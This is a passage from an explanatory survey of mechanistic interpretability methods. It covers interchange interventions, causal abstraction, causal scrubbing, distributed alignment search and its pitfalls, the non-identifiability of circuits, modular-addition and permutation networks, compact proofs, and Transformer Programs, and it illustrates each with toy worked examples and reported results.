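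Another result held up better. Some tasks require two proof rules together, and their circuits contain components that the circuits for the separate rules lack. When Sheng and Fu ablated these extra components in the sparse network, accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is evidence that the components contribute to the combined tasks, but it doesn't show what they compute. Sheng and Fu recommend that studies report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and how much overlap to expect by chance.

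## Tests that swap internal states

A circuit's faithfulness score doesn't test explanations of what its components do. To test whether a rule is causally faithful, researchers also need a claim about where the network stores the result of each step in the rule.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates such a test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y, stores the sum at location L, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input of (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, but replaces the activations at L with those from a source input of (4, 5, 6), which is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. The hypothesis also needs a location for z, and both locations must pass this test for every pair of inputs.

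An interchange intervention gives better evidence than a probe, a small model trained to read a value from a network's activations. A probe might find the sum of two inputs in activations that the rest of the network does not use, but swapping those activations would not change the output. Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two networks trained to classify logical relations between sentences. A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and its internal states partly matched the steps of the logical procedure that had generated the correct answers. A simpler recurrent network was right 46% of the time, and its states showed no such match.

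### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general theory. They treat the rule and the network as two causal models, each consisting of variables and a function that calculates each variable's value from the others. An alignment gives every variable in the rule its own group of network units, and a function that translates those units' activations into the variable's value. The groups can't overlap, and some units may belong to none. The rule is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every matching pair of interventions,

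translation of the network's state after the intervention = the rule's state after the matching intervention

This definition needs the alignment. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, two models can agree under matching interventions without that agreement showing where the network represents each variable. In this framework, ordinary fidelity is the special case in which the rule has only an input and an output, so there are no internal states to swap.

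Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy. This is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the rule give the same answer after the swap.

### Sixty-four swaps

In the toy example, network A has one hidden unit that adds up all three inputs, and network B has one for each pair. The following rule has perfect fidelity to both:

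P = x1 AND x2

output = P OR (x3 AND (x1 OR x2))

With eight possible inputs, there are 64 pairs of base and source. For each pair, the rule takes P from the source and everything else from the base. If the base is (0, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 1, 0), P becomes 1 and the rule predicts yes.

In network B, the obvious candidate for P is the first hidden unit, which fires when x1 and x2 are both on. In network A, the only candidate is the single hidden unit. Swapping in that unit's value from the source input makes A give the source's answer, whatever the base input was.

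| Source inputs | P | A's answer after the swap | Swaps where A matches the rule | Swaps where B matches the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | 1 | yes | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) | 0 | no | 20 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| (0,1,1), (1,0,1) | 0 | yes | 6 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Total | | | 42 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

The test therefore distinguishes two networks that no fidelity score could tell apart. But it confirms only the step P. B has no unit for "x1 OR x2", so the rest of the rule still misdescribes how B works.

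A scores 42 out of 64, or 66%, which is lower than the 50 that a unit with no connection to the output would score. Swapping P changes the rule's answer in only 14 of the 64 pairs, so a swap that does nothing is right in the other 50. In the 14 pairs where the answer should change, B's unit matches the rule every time, A's unit 12 times and the unconnected unit never. A loses most of its points in the other 50 pairs, where swapping its unit sometimes changes the answer when it shouldn't, because the unit carries the whole answer and not just P. An interchange-intervention accuracy therefore means little without a baseline such as the unconnected unit's score.

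### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It checks whether the things a hypothesis treats as irrelevant affect the network's performance. The hypothesis specifies what information each component carries. The researcher replaces each component's activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those for which that information is the same. If the hypothesis leaves a component out, the replacement comes from an input chosen at random from all inputs. The researcher works back through the network, making these replacements, and measures how much of its performance remains.

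Consider the hypothesis that B's first hidden unit carries only P. On the input (0, 0, 0), P is 0, so the replacement can come from any of the six inputs where P is 0. The unit is off for all six, so the answer never changes. Under the hypothesis that A's hidden unit carries only P, the same replacement turns the unit on a third of the time, because (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are among the six. Averaged over all eight inputs, A keeps its original answer 67% of the time.

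A hypothesis that places P in an unconnected unit would pass this step, since resampling that unit has no effect. But it would leave out the units that produce the answers, and resampling those would make the answers worse. *Causal Abstraction* expresses causal scrubbing, path patching and circuit analysis in the same formal terms as the swaps above.

### Learning where a variable is

Trained networks rarely reserve a unit for a single variable. Suppose a network stores one variable as the sum of two units' activations and another as their difference. Swapping either unit alone would change both variables. If the base activations are (3, 1) and the source activations are (5, 5), swapping only the sum means taking the sum, 10, from the source and keeping the difference, 2, from the base, which gives (6, 4). This is equivalent to rotating the axes by 45 degrees, swapping one coordinate and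 rotating back.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. The researcher chooses a rule, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answers after each swap match the rule's predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, in that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Earlier researchers had found no groups of units that matched the obvious algorithm, which first compares the objects within each pair, but a rotation revealed the match.

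Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method so that it also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They applied this version, Boundless DAS, to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four rules for it:

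- Check whether the price is above the lower limit, and use the result in the final answer.
- Check both limits separately, and answer yes if the price passes both.
- Find the midpoint of the range, and compare the price's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- Store the range as a single item, and check whether the price falls inside it.

All four rules give the correct answer to every question, so they have the same fidelity to Alpaca, but their predictions differ under a swap. Suppose the base question is whether $5 is between $2 and $7, and the source question is whether $3 is between $4 and $8. Under the first rule, the swap replaces the base's result with "not above the lower limit", so the answer becomes no. Under the last rule, the swap replaces the base's range with $4 to $8, so the answer is still yes.

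The two rules that check the limits reached accuracies of at least 0.85 at their best locations, compared with about 0.50 for a random rotation. The other two peaked at about 0.72, compared with a baseline of about 0.60. This closed only about half the gap between their baseline and Alpaca's own accuracy, which is a rough upper limit on these scores. Wu and colleagues also found that the alignment still held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

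This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each limit, but each rotation contains 16.8 million learned numbers, and the published scores come from the best of three runs. Other rules could also pass the test, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can align with one network.

### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 that a swap along a learned direction can succeed by a route the network doesn't normally use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain that the learned direction in such cases combines two others. The first distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and the second affects the output but is dormant, meaning that it doesn't normally vary between inputs.

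For example, a small network might have one input, x, and three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy x, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping the sum of units 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The network only ever uses unit 3, which the swap leaves at 0. The swap still changes the output to the source's answer, so x appears to act through units 1 and 2. This happens because the swap keeps the difference between units 1 and 2 at its base value, which forces half of unit 1's change onto unit 2, a unit that is never active on real inputs. Swapping both units completely gives (1, 0, 0) and leaves the output at 0. A swap that works along one direction is therefore suspicious if it fails for a larger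 set of units containing that direction.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and others argued that a genuine variable can also lie partly along a direction that later layers ignore, so using such a direction doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. The small network shows this too. Swapping the sum of units 1 and 3 copies the useless unit 1, but it changes the output through unit 3, as the network itself does. Wu, Geiger and others are right that an ignored component isn't enough to discredit a swap, but it's still necessary to check which pathway produced the effect.

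### Any algorithm in any network

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Some networks store information in ways that a rotation can't separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks in which the direction of the activation vector encodes the input symbol and the vector's magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the sequence.

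Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input;
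- every answer is obtainable from some set of activations in each layer;
- the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one left over in each layer;
- the network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights meets the second one with probability 1, ignoring rounding. Network A doesn't meet it. Its hidden unit has the same value for (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), but P differs between them, so no map, however complicated, can recover P from that unit.

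Roughly speaking, the proof turns the map into a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the map can calculate every variable in the algorithm from them. Swapping coordinates then usually produces a combination that no real input has. That combination has no activations assigned to it yet, so the proof assigns it some that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer from some activations.

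Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps, using neural networks that can run in reverse. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations had scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. The flexible maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. The maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

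The results for language models were more extreme. The rule was to check whether the names in an indirect-object sentence come in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A, and choose the name accordingly. Flexible maps aligned this rule almost perfectly with untrained Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained models that were too small to learn the task. None of these models can do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

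One rule for the object task copies the first object and calculates everything else at the end. The theorem guarantees a perfect map for this rule, but the trained maps scored about 50% on new swaps. They could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so they were probably too small to represent the map that the proof describes.

### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

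Researchers can avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, but they then have to assume that the network stores its variables linearly. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps approached a perfect score only by the end of training, in step with the model's own progress. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally. An earlier debate over how powerful a probe should be also ended without agreement. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, while Sutter and colleagues cite days of the week that lie on a circle and numbers that lie on a helix. The disagreement may be partly about words, since a circle still fits inside a two-dimensional subspace that a linear map can isolate.

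Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs is more informative. In the first experiments on indirect objects, the training and test sentences differed but shared some names. When Sutter and colleagues gave the two sets entirely different names, the flexible map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, so its earlier success there had depended on familiar names. On the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly, and the linear map also did fairly well.

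Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion in a minimal sense. If any map is allowed, every network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task, and the map tells a researcher how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't tried. If a child compares shapes and facial expressions by first judging whether each pair matches, the same procedure should work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. A map that depends on accidental details of familiar inputs gives no reason to expect the procedure to carry over. They think the right restriction on maps may depend on the kind of system and the task.

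*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to compare two networks without specifying the algorithm either one uses. The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then tests whether the internal activations of one network's variants resemble those of the other's. The trial used six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each. Similarity averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the numbers, and 0.01 between those and the two that count them. The method measures similarity by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into another, so it still depends on the linearity assumption.

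### Linear maps can also mislead

In November 2026, *Parasite Features* showed that restricting the map to linear functions isn't enough. The paper begins with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose we add a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping along the combined direction makes the model output "the man are" when the source sentence is about a woman, so the test appears to confirm that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

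The model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, unlike the dormant unit in the earlier illusion. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another controls the output, and the groups are compact enough compared with the distance from the point where the output changes. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

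They found such a map for the gender rule in Pythia-1B, a model that handles ordinary agreement well. Because that rule was implausible to begin with, they also tested a plausible one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The MIB benchmark had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, might store this carry as a variable. If so, replacing it with the carry of zero from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find the variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates reliably produced the predicted changes.

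Several results suggest that the model doesn't use this variable. Within the two coordinates, the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one is at right angles to the direction that changes the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions can line up. The same kind of map could also link the carry to changing the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense as a step in addition. Removing both coordinates reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random ones left it at 99.12% on average.

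The ablation result is weaker evidence than it looks because other components may compensate for the missing ones, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did for the name mover heads.

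## When several mechanisms fit the same evidence

The carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B passed an intervention test although the model probably doesn't use it. That could be a rare accident, or such tests could routinely accept many explanations that contradict one another. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one the evidence permits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough that they could try nearly every candidate explanation.

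### Searching small networks exhaustively

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on. They explained the network with both strategies that researchers use on larger models.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret its units. Researchers tested every possible circuit in a network that computes XOR, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each circuit's units with logic gates such as AND and OR. A set of labels was valid if a cut-off split each unit's activations into the 0s and 1s that its gate would output from the previous layer's values. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid sets of labels in total, an average of 536 each.

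The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for places where the network might store the algorithm's steps. Méloux and colleagues tested these places with interchange interventions and accepted only perfect scores. They found 159 perfect alignments for just two candidate algorithms, including some for each.

The totals overstate how different some of these explanations are. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit. In half of them, one unit in the first layer means "not both inputs" and another means "neither input". In the other half, the labels are swapped. The published cut-offs show that both units are most active when no input is on, less active when one is on and least active when both are. Each unit therefore tracks the number of inputs that are on, and can be read as either logic gate depending on where the cut-off is placed.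 Kolen had objected to state machines on similar grounds, because the observer chooses how to divide the activations.

The same network aligned with four of 56 possible formulas for XOR. Two of the four, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", differ only in that they store opposite intermediate values. But the network also had two different units that could each hold "at least one", and that difference is not just a matter of wording. Each step in these alignments is stored in a single unit, so the ambiguity arises even without the complex non-linear maps that can align almost any algorithm with almost any network.

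As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had just one valid set of labels, and fewer than 2% had just one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as one would expect if this left fewer spare units, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates.

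Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models are much larger but also perform many more tasks, and these experiments don't show whether size or the number of tasks would have the stronger effect.

### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt was a list of unrelated words. It gave five words, a sixth, ten more, and then the first five again, and the model had to repeat the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixture of them, and ran the ACDC search on three separate samples from each,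 which produced 15 circuits per model.

The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared 36.6% of the connections that appeared in either, and two from the same band shared only 38.5%. Repeating the search therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words did.

Bayat Makou and colleagues count two circuits as one mechanism if they are interchangeable in use. A circuit from one band must work on the other bands, and the connections found only for one band must not help that band in particular. Internal states from one band must also work when they replace states from another.

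In the four larger models, circuits from the two less common bands scored 92% to 97% on the two more common ones. Circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% to 92% on the less common ones, apparently because the circuits for common words were smaller. To test the connections found for only one kind of prompt, the researchers added them to the connections found for all five kinds. The added connections raised accuracy on the other kinds by 81% to 97% as much as on the kind they came from. Swapping internal states between bands worked as well as swapping them within a band, to within 0.4 percentage points.

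A control experiment tested whether the method can detect a real difference. Six small transformers learned two rules, copying a word from the prompt and answering from a memorised table, with a cue at the start of the prompt indicating which to use. Connections found only for one rule did not help with the other. On subject-verb agreement, by contrast, circuits from different frequency bands again differed in their connections but mostly worked on one another's prompts.

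This is good evidence that the models have no separate mechanism for rare words. It's weaker evidence that all the circuits describe one mechanism. The swaps replaced the model's whole running total at the last token, and they worked best in a late layer (layer 21 of 24 in the largest model). By then the total may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed however the model found it. The two rules in the control experiment also gave different answers. If a network had two routes to the same answer and used both on every prompt, a circuit for either route would work on all the prompts, and this method would count them as one. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with several independent pathways.

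Their results also depend on counting only the connections that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. Doing that here raised the accuracy of the shared connections by 22 to 85 percentage points, which would have hidden most of the differences between circuits.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

If one interpretation can fit many circuits, comparing two circuits may reveal little about whether two networks work alike. Sun and Toneva therefore compare families of networks in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, based on this idea, compares variants of each network, and it distinguished hand-written sorting algorithms from counting ones. The score is 0 if each network's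 activations are always closer to its own variant's than to the other network's, and 1 if they are closer only half the time.

Sun and Toneva also applied the test to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and made the variants by altering components outside each model's circuit. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. The average scores matched those findings, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such scores are reliable, someone could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

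However, the variants are only as reliable as the circuits used to make them. If a circuit omits an important component, as a search on GPT-2 might miss the backup heads, altering that component could change how the network works. A high score also shows only that two networks are alike, so a wrong interpretation of the small model would be equally wrong for the large one.

### Two ways to add on a clock

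The longest case history comes from small networks trained on arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described how a trained network does this addition with trigonometry. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues found similar networks that use another method, and named the two methods Clock and Pizza.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) sets out the difference. Both methods place each number a on a circle:

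position of a = (cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

Here n is the number at which counting starts again, and the frequency f sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. A Clock network adds the two angles, which requires multiplication because cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β. A Pizza network adds the two positions as arrows from the centre. Their sum points halfway between them, and doubling its angle gives the answer.

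The table shows four sums on a 12-hour clock with f = 1. All of them equal 2, which is at 60°.

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Clock: total angle | Pizza: angle of combined arrow | Pizza: length of combined arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 60° | 30° | 2.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 420° = 60° | 210° | 1.73 |
| 9 + 5 | 270°, 150° | 420° = 60° | 210° | 1.00 |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | 420° = 60° | none | 0 |

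Doubling either 30° or 210° gives 60°. But when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their arrows cancel and a Pizza network gets no information from that frequency. It then has to rely on other frequencies, and all these networks learn several.

Both kinds of network can give the right answers, but their confidence can distinguish them, because the Pizza method gives a weaker signal when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues proposed a measure of this, called distance irrelevance, and another called gradient symmetricity, which compares the effects of small changes to the two inputs. Their discovery showed that the account Nanda and colleagues had given of their own network can't be assumed to hold for a similar network that performs the same task equally well, though it didn't refute the account itself.

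*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods carry out the same more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that remainders can identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In one Pizza network, where the numbers wrap round at 59, a group of neurons with frequency 15 favours answers about 59/15, or 3.93, apart. This gives something like the answer's remainder when divided by 4, and groups with other frequencies narrow the answer further. The same pattern appears in Clock networks.

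### Two accounts of permutation networks

Clock and Pizza were descriptions of different networks. For a related task, two teams gave conflicting accounts of the same kind of network, which had one hidden layer. The network receives two permutations, or rearrangements, of five items and has to output the result of doing one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

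In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Permutations can be represented by matrices so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for both inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that work with partial facts, such as whether the item in place 5 ends up in place 1. Suppose the first permutation moves that item to place k, and the second moves whatever is in place j to place 1. The item ends up in place 1 exactly when j and k are the same. The neuron adds one number that depends on k and another that depends on j:

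| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number added for j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero only when j = k. If the total is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that puts the item in place 1. If it is negative, the neuron doesn't fire, but a second neuron with the signs reversed does. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing places, and knowing which ones hold identifies the whole permutation. The permutations that share a given combination form a coset.

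Stander and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence for the matrix account. The network's output scores correlated with a quantity calculated from the matrices. The input and output weights seemed to work as a table of matrices, and the hidden neurons seemed to multiply them. Ablations also showed that the proposed circuit produced most of the network's performance. They argue that the correlation and the ablations fit their own account equally well. They couldn't find the table or the multiplication, except for the simplest representation, which records only whether a permutation is odd or even.

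Their own account passed a longer series of tests on 128 networks. In the median network, 24 of the 128 neurons fitted the coset pattern less closely than the rest. Removing all neurons that fitted this poorly left accuracy at 100% in at least three quarters of the networks. They also made changes whose effects the account predicted:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
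| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change even reduced the network's error. This makes sense if a neuron detects whether its total is zero, since the absolute value responds to negative totals as well as positive ones. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. Based on this evidence, Stander and colleagues wrote that they had completely reverse engineered the networks.

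Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts were incomplete. The matrix account didn't explain how ReLU units could carry out the multiplication. The coset account required the two numbers to cancel in the right cases, but many sets of numbers do that, and some also give totals near zero in the wrong cases. It also barely addressed the output weights and left out the biases.

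Their revision combines the two. It represents permutations of four items as rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, which rearrange its four corners. For five items, the shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. The matrices in the older account describe these movements. Each neuron tracks one pair of corners, so its activation is the same for all permutations that move those two corners in the same way, which is the coset pattern. Under the revised account, a complete circuit has at least one neuron for every pair of corners, and all the neurons measure positions along the same direction.

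This explained why networks learned one matrix representation much more often than another of the same size. The difference had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the two should have been equally easy to learn. The smallest set of corners for the representation learned more often has 5 members and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has 10 and needs 100.

### Proofs as a test of an explanation

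Wu and colleagues then compared explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program receives the network's weights and an explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to be valid even if the explanation is false. For the permutation networks, the program works in four steps:

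1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a lower limit on the idealised network's margin, which is how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's margin could differ from the idealised one.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the possible difference. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

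If the idealised network favours the right answer by a margin of at least 6, and the real network differs from it by at most 4, the real network still favours the right answer by at least 2. A wrong explanation produces an idealised network unlike the real one. The difference might then be as large as 20, and a margin of 6 would not be enough for a proof, even if the real network were always right. An incomplete explanation also gives a weak guarantee, because the program has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open.

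Running the network on every possible pair of inputs gives a perfect guarantee without any explanation. An explanation must therefore shorten the proof while keeping the guarantee high. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. The revised account shortens the proof by making the idealised network symmetrical. That network's scores depend only on how a possible answer differs from the right one, so checking one pair covers all 14,400.

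Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and compared three proofs:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Revised account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

They report that neither earlier account gave a useful guarantee by itself. The matrix account did not explain the ReLU step, so it was of little use in a proof.

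The revised account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest, which produced the 50.4% average. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks didn't match their account. In some, the neurons didn't all measure along the same direction, and in others some pairs of corners had no neuron. For the other 55 networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs showed gaps in the explanation that high accuracy would have hidden.

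A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, though, because someone first has to turn the informal account into a program. A more careful translation might have given the coset account a better result. A high guarantee also doesn't rule out a second explanation that would support an equally short proof.

The intervention tests were weaker evidence for the coset account than they had seemed. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset study's changes on a network for which they knew the account couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction. Passing the tests therefore supported the account only modestly, though failing them would have counted strongly against it.

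Compact proofs have so far worked only on very small networks. Gross and colleagues used one-layer transformers without MLP layers, trained to find the largest of several numbers. They found that the main obstacle was the accumulation of small, patternless errors. A proof has to assume that all these errors push towards the wrong answer, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

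### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one. Méloux and colleagues point out that this assumption usually goes unstated. There is a good argument for requiring uniqueness when someone claims to have found the mechanism, because two explanations that place the same step in different units can lead to different predictions about what happens when one of those units changes. Choosing the simpler explanation isn't a convincing solution, since having one fewer unit is little evidence that it is true. Méloux and colleagues instead suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for every internal state and justify what it leaves out.

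A second view is that a class of equivalent explanations is enough. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs select. Sun and Toneva build the same idea into their definition by comparing all possible implementations of an interpretation. This avoids giving weight to accidents of the search. But the class depends on the test of equivalence, and a test that compares only answers would put networks A and B in the same class.

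Several explanations can also be true at different levels of detail. A network may use the Pizza method to combine approximate remainders, just as a program may use a particular algorithm to sort a list. This doesn't resolve the problem in the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

They also describe a more pragmatic position, that an explanation only has to let us predict and control the network. Wu, Geiger and others took this position when they defended swaps along learned directions. This standard is reasonable if the predictions include the changes that matter to the user. For example, the remainder account is enough to explain why a network uses several frequencies, but predicting which sums will give the network a weak signal at one frequency requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza.

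An incomplete explanation can still contain observations that hold up in later work. Wu and colleagues trained 100 permutation networks, and all of them had both the matrix pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found and the coset pattern that Stander and colleagues found. Both patterns were real properties of the neurons, but neither was enough to explain how the neurons together produced the right answer.

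## Rules and programs tied to parts of the network

Even for the small permutation networks, working out the mechanism after training took several attempts and left gaps. One way to avoid this work is to design a network so that each part corresponds to a readable instruction. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) with small transformers that can be converted into Python code.

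### Transformers that convert to code

A Transformer Program stores each piece of information as a named variable with its own coordinates, whereas in an ordinary transformer many pieces of information can overlap in the running total at each token position. Each component reads a few variables and writes a new one. An attention head has a table that maps each value of one variable to the value of another variable to look for. Some heads copy a value from the closest matching position, and others count the matches. The MLP layers are lookup tables.

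One of these programs completes sequences such as a, 1, b, 2, b, 2, a, where the right answer is 1 because 1 followed the earlier a. The first head gives every position a copy of the token before it, so the position that contains 1 also records "a". At the final a, the second head attends to the position that has recorded "a" and copies the 1 from it.

Gradient descent can't adjust which variables a head reads in small steps, because the choice is all-or-nothing. During training, each head therefore uses a weighted mixture of the options, and training gradually shifts the weight towards one of them. The final network keeps only the most probable option for each choice. It then performs the same operations as the Python code, so the code is causally faithful by construction: changing a variable in the code has the same effect as changing the matching activation.

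The restrictions make the networks less capable. On five of seven simple tasks, such as sorting or reversing a short sequence, Transformer Programs got more than 99% of output tokens right, but on ranking symbols by frequency they got 75.7%. Standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, and in the hardest setting they were over 50 percentage points ahead. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training procedure, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand, but training did not find one. The restrictions did no harm on one practical task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports, where the best program had an F1 score of 76.1 and a standard transformer 70.5.

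Code that reproduces a network exactly can still be hard to understand. A program for sorting was about 300 lines long, not counting the weights that combine its variables into an answer. One of its heads attends to a 1 when the program fills an early position and to a 4 when it fills a later one. Either match only makes some answers more likely.

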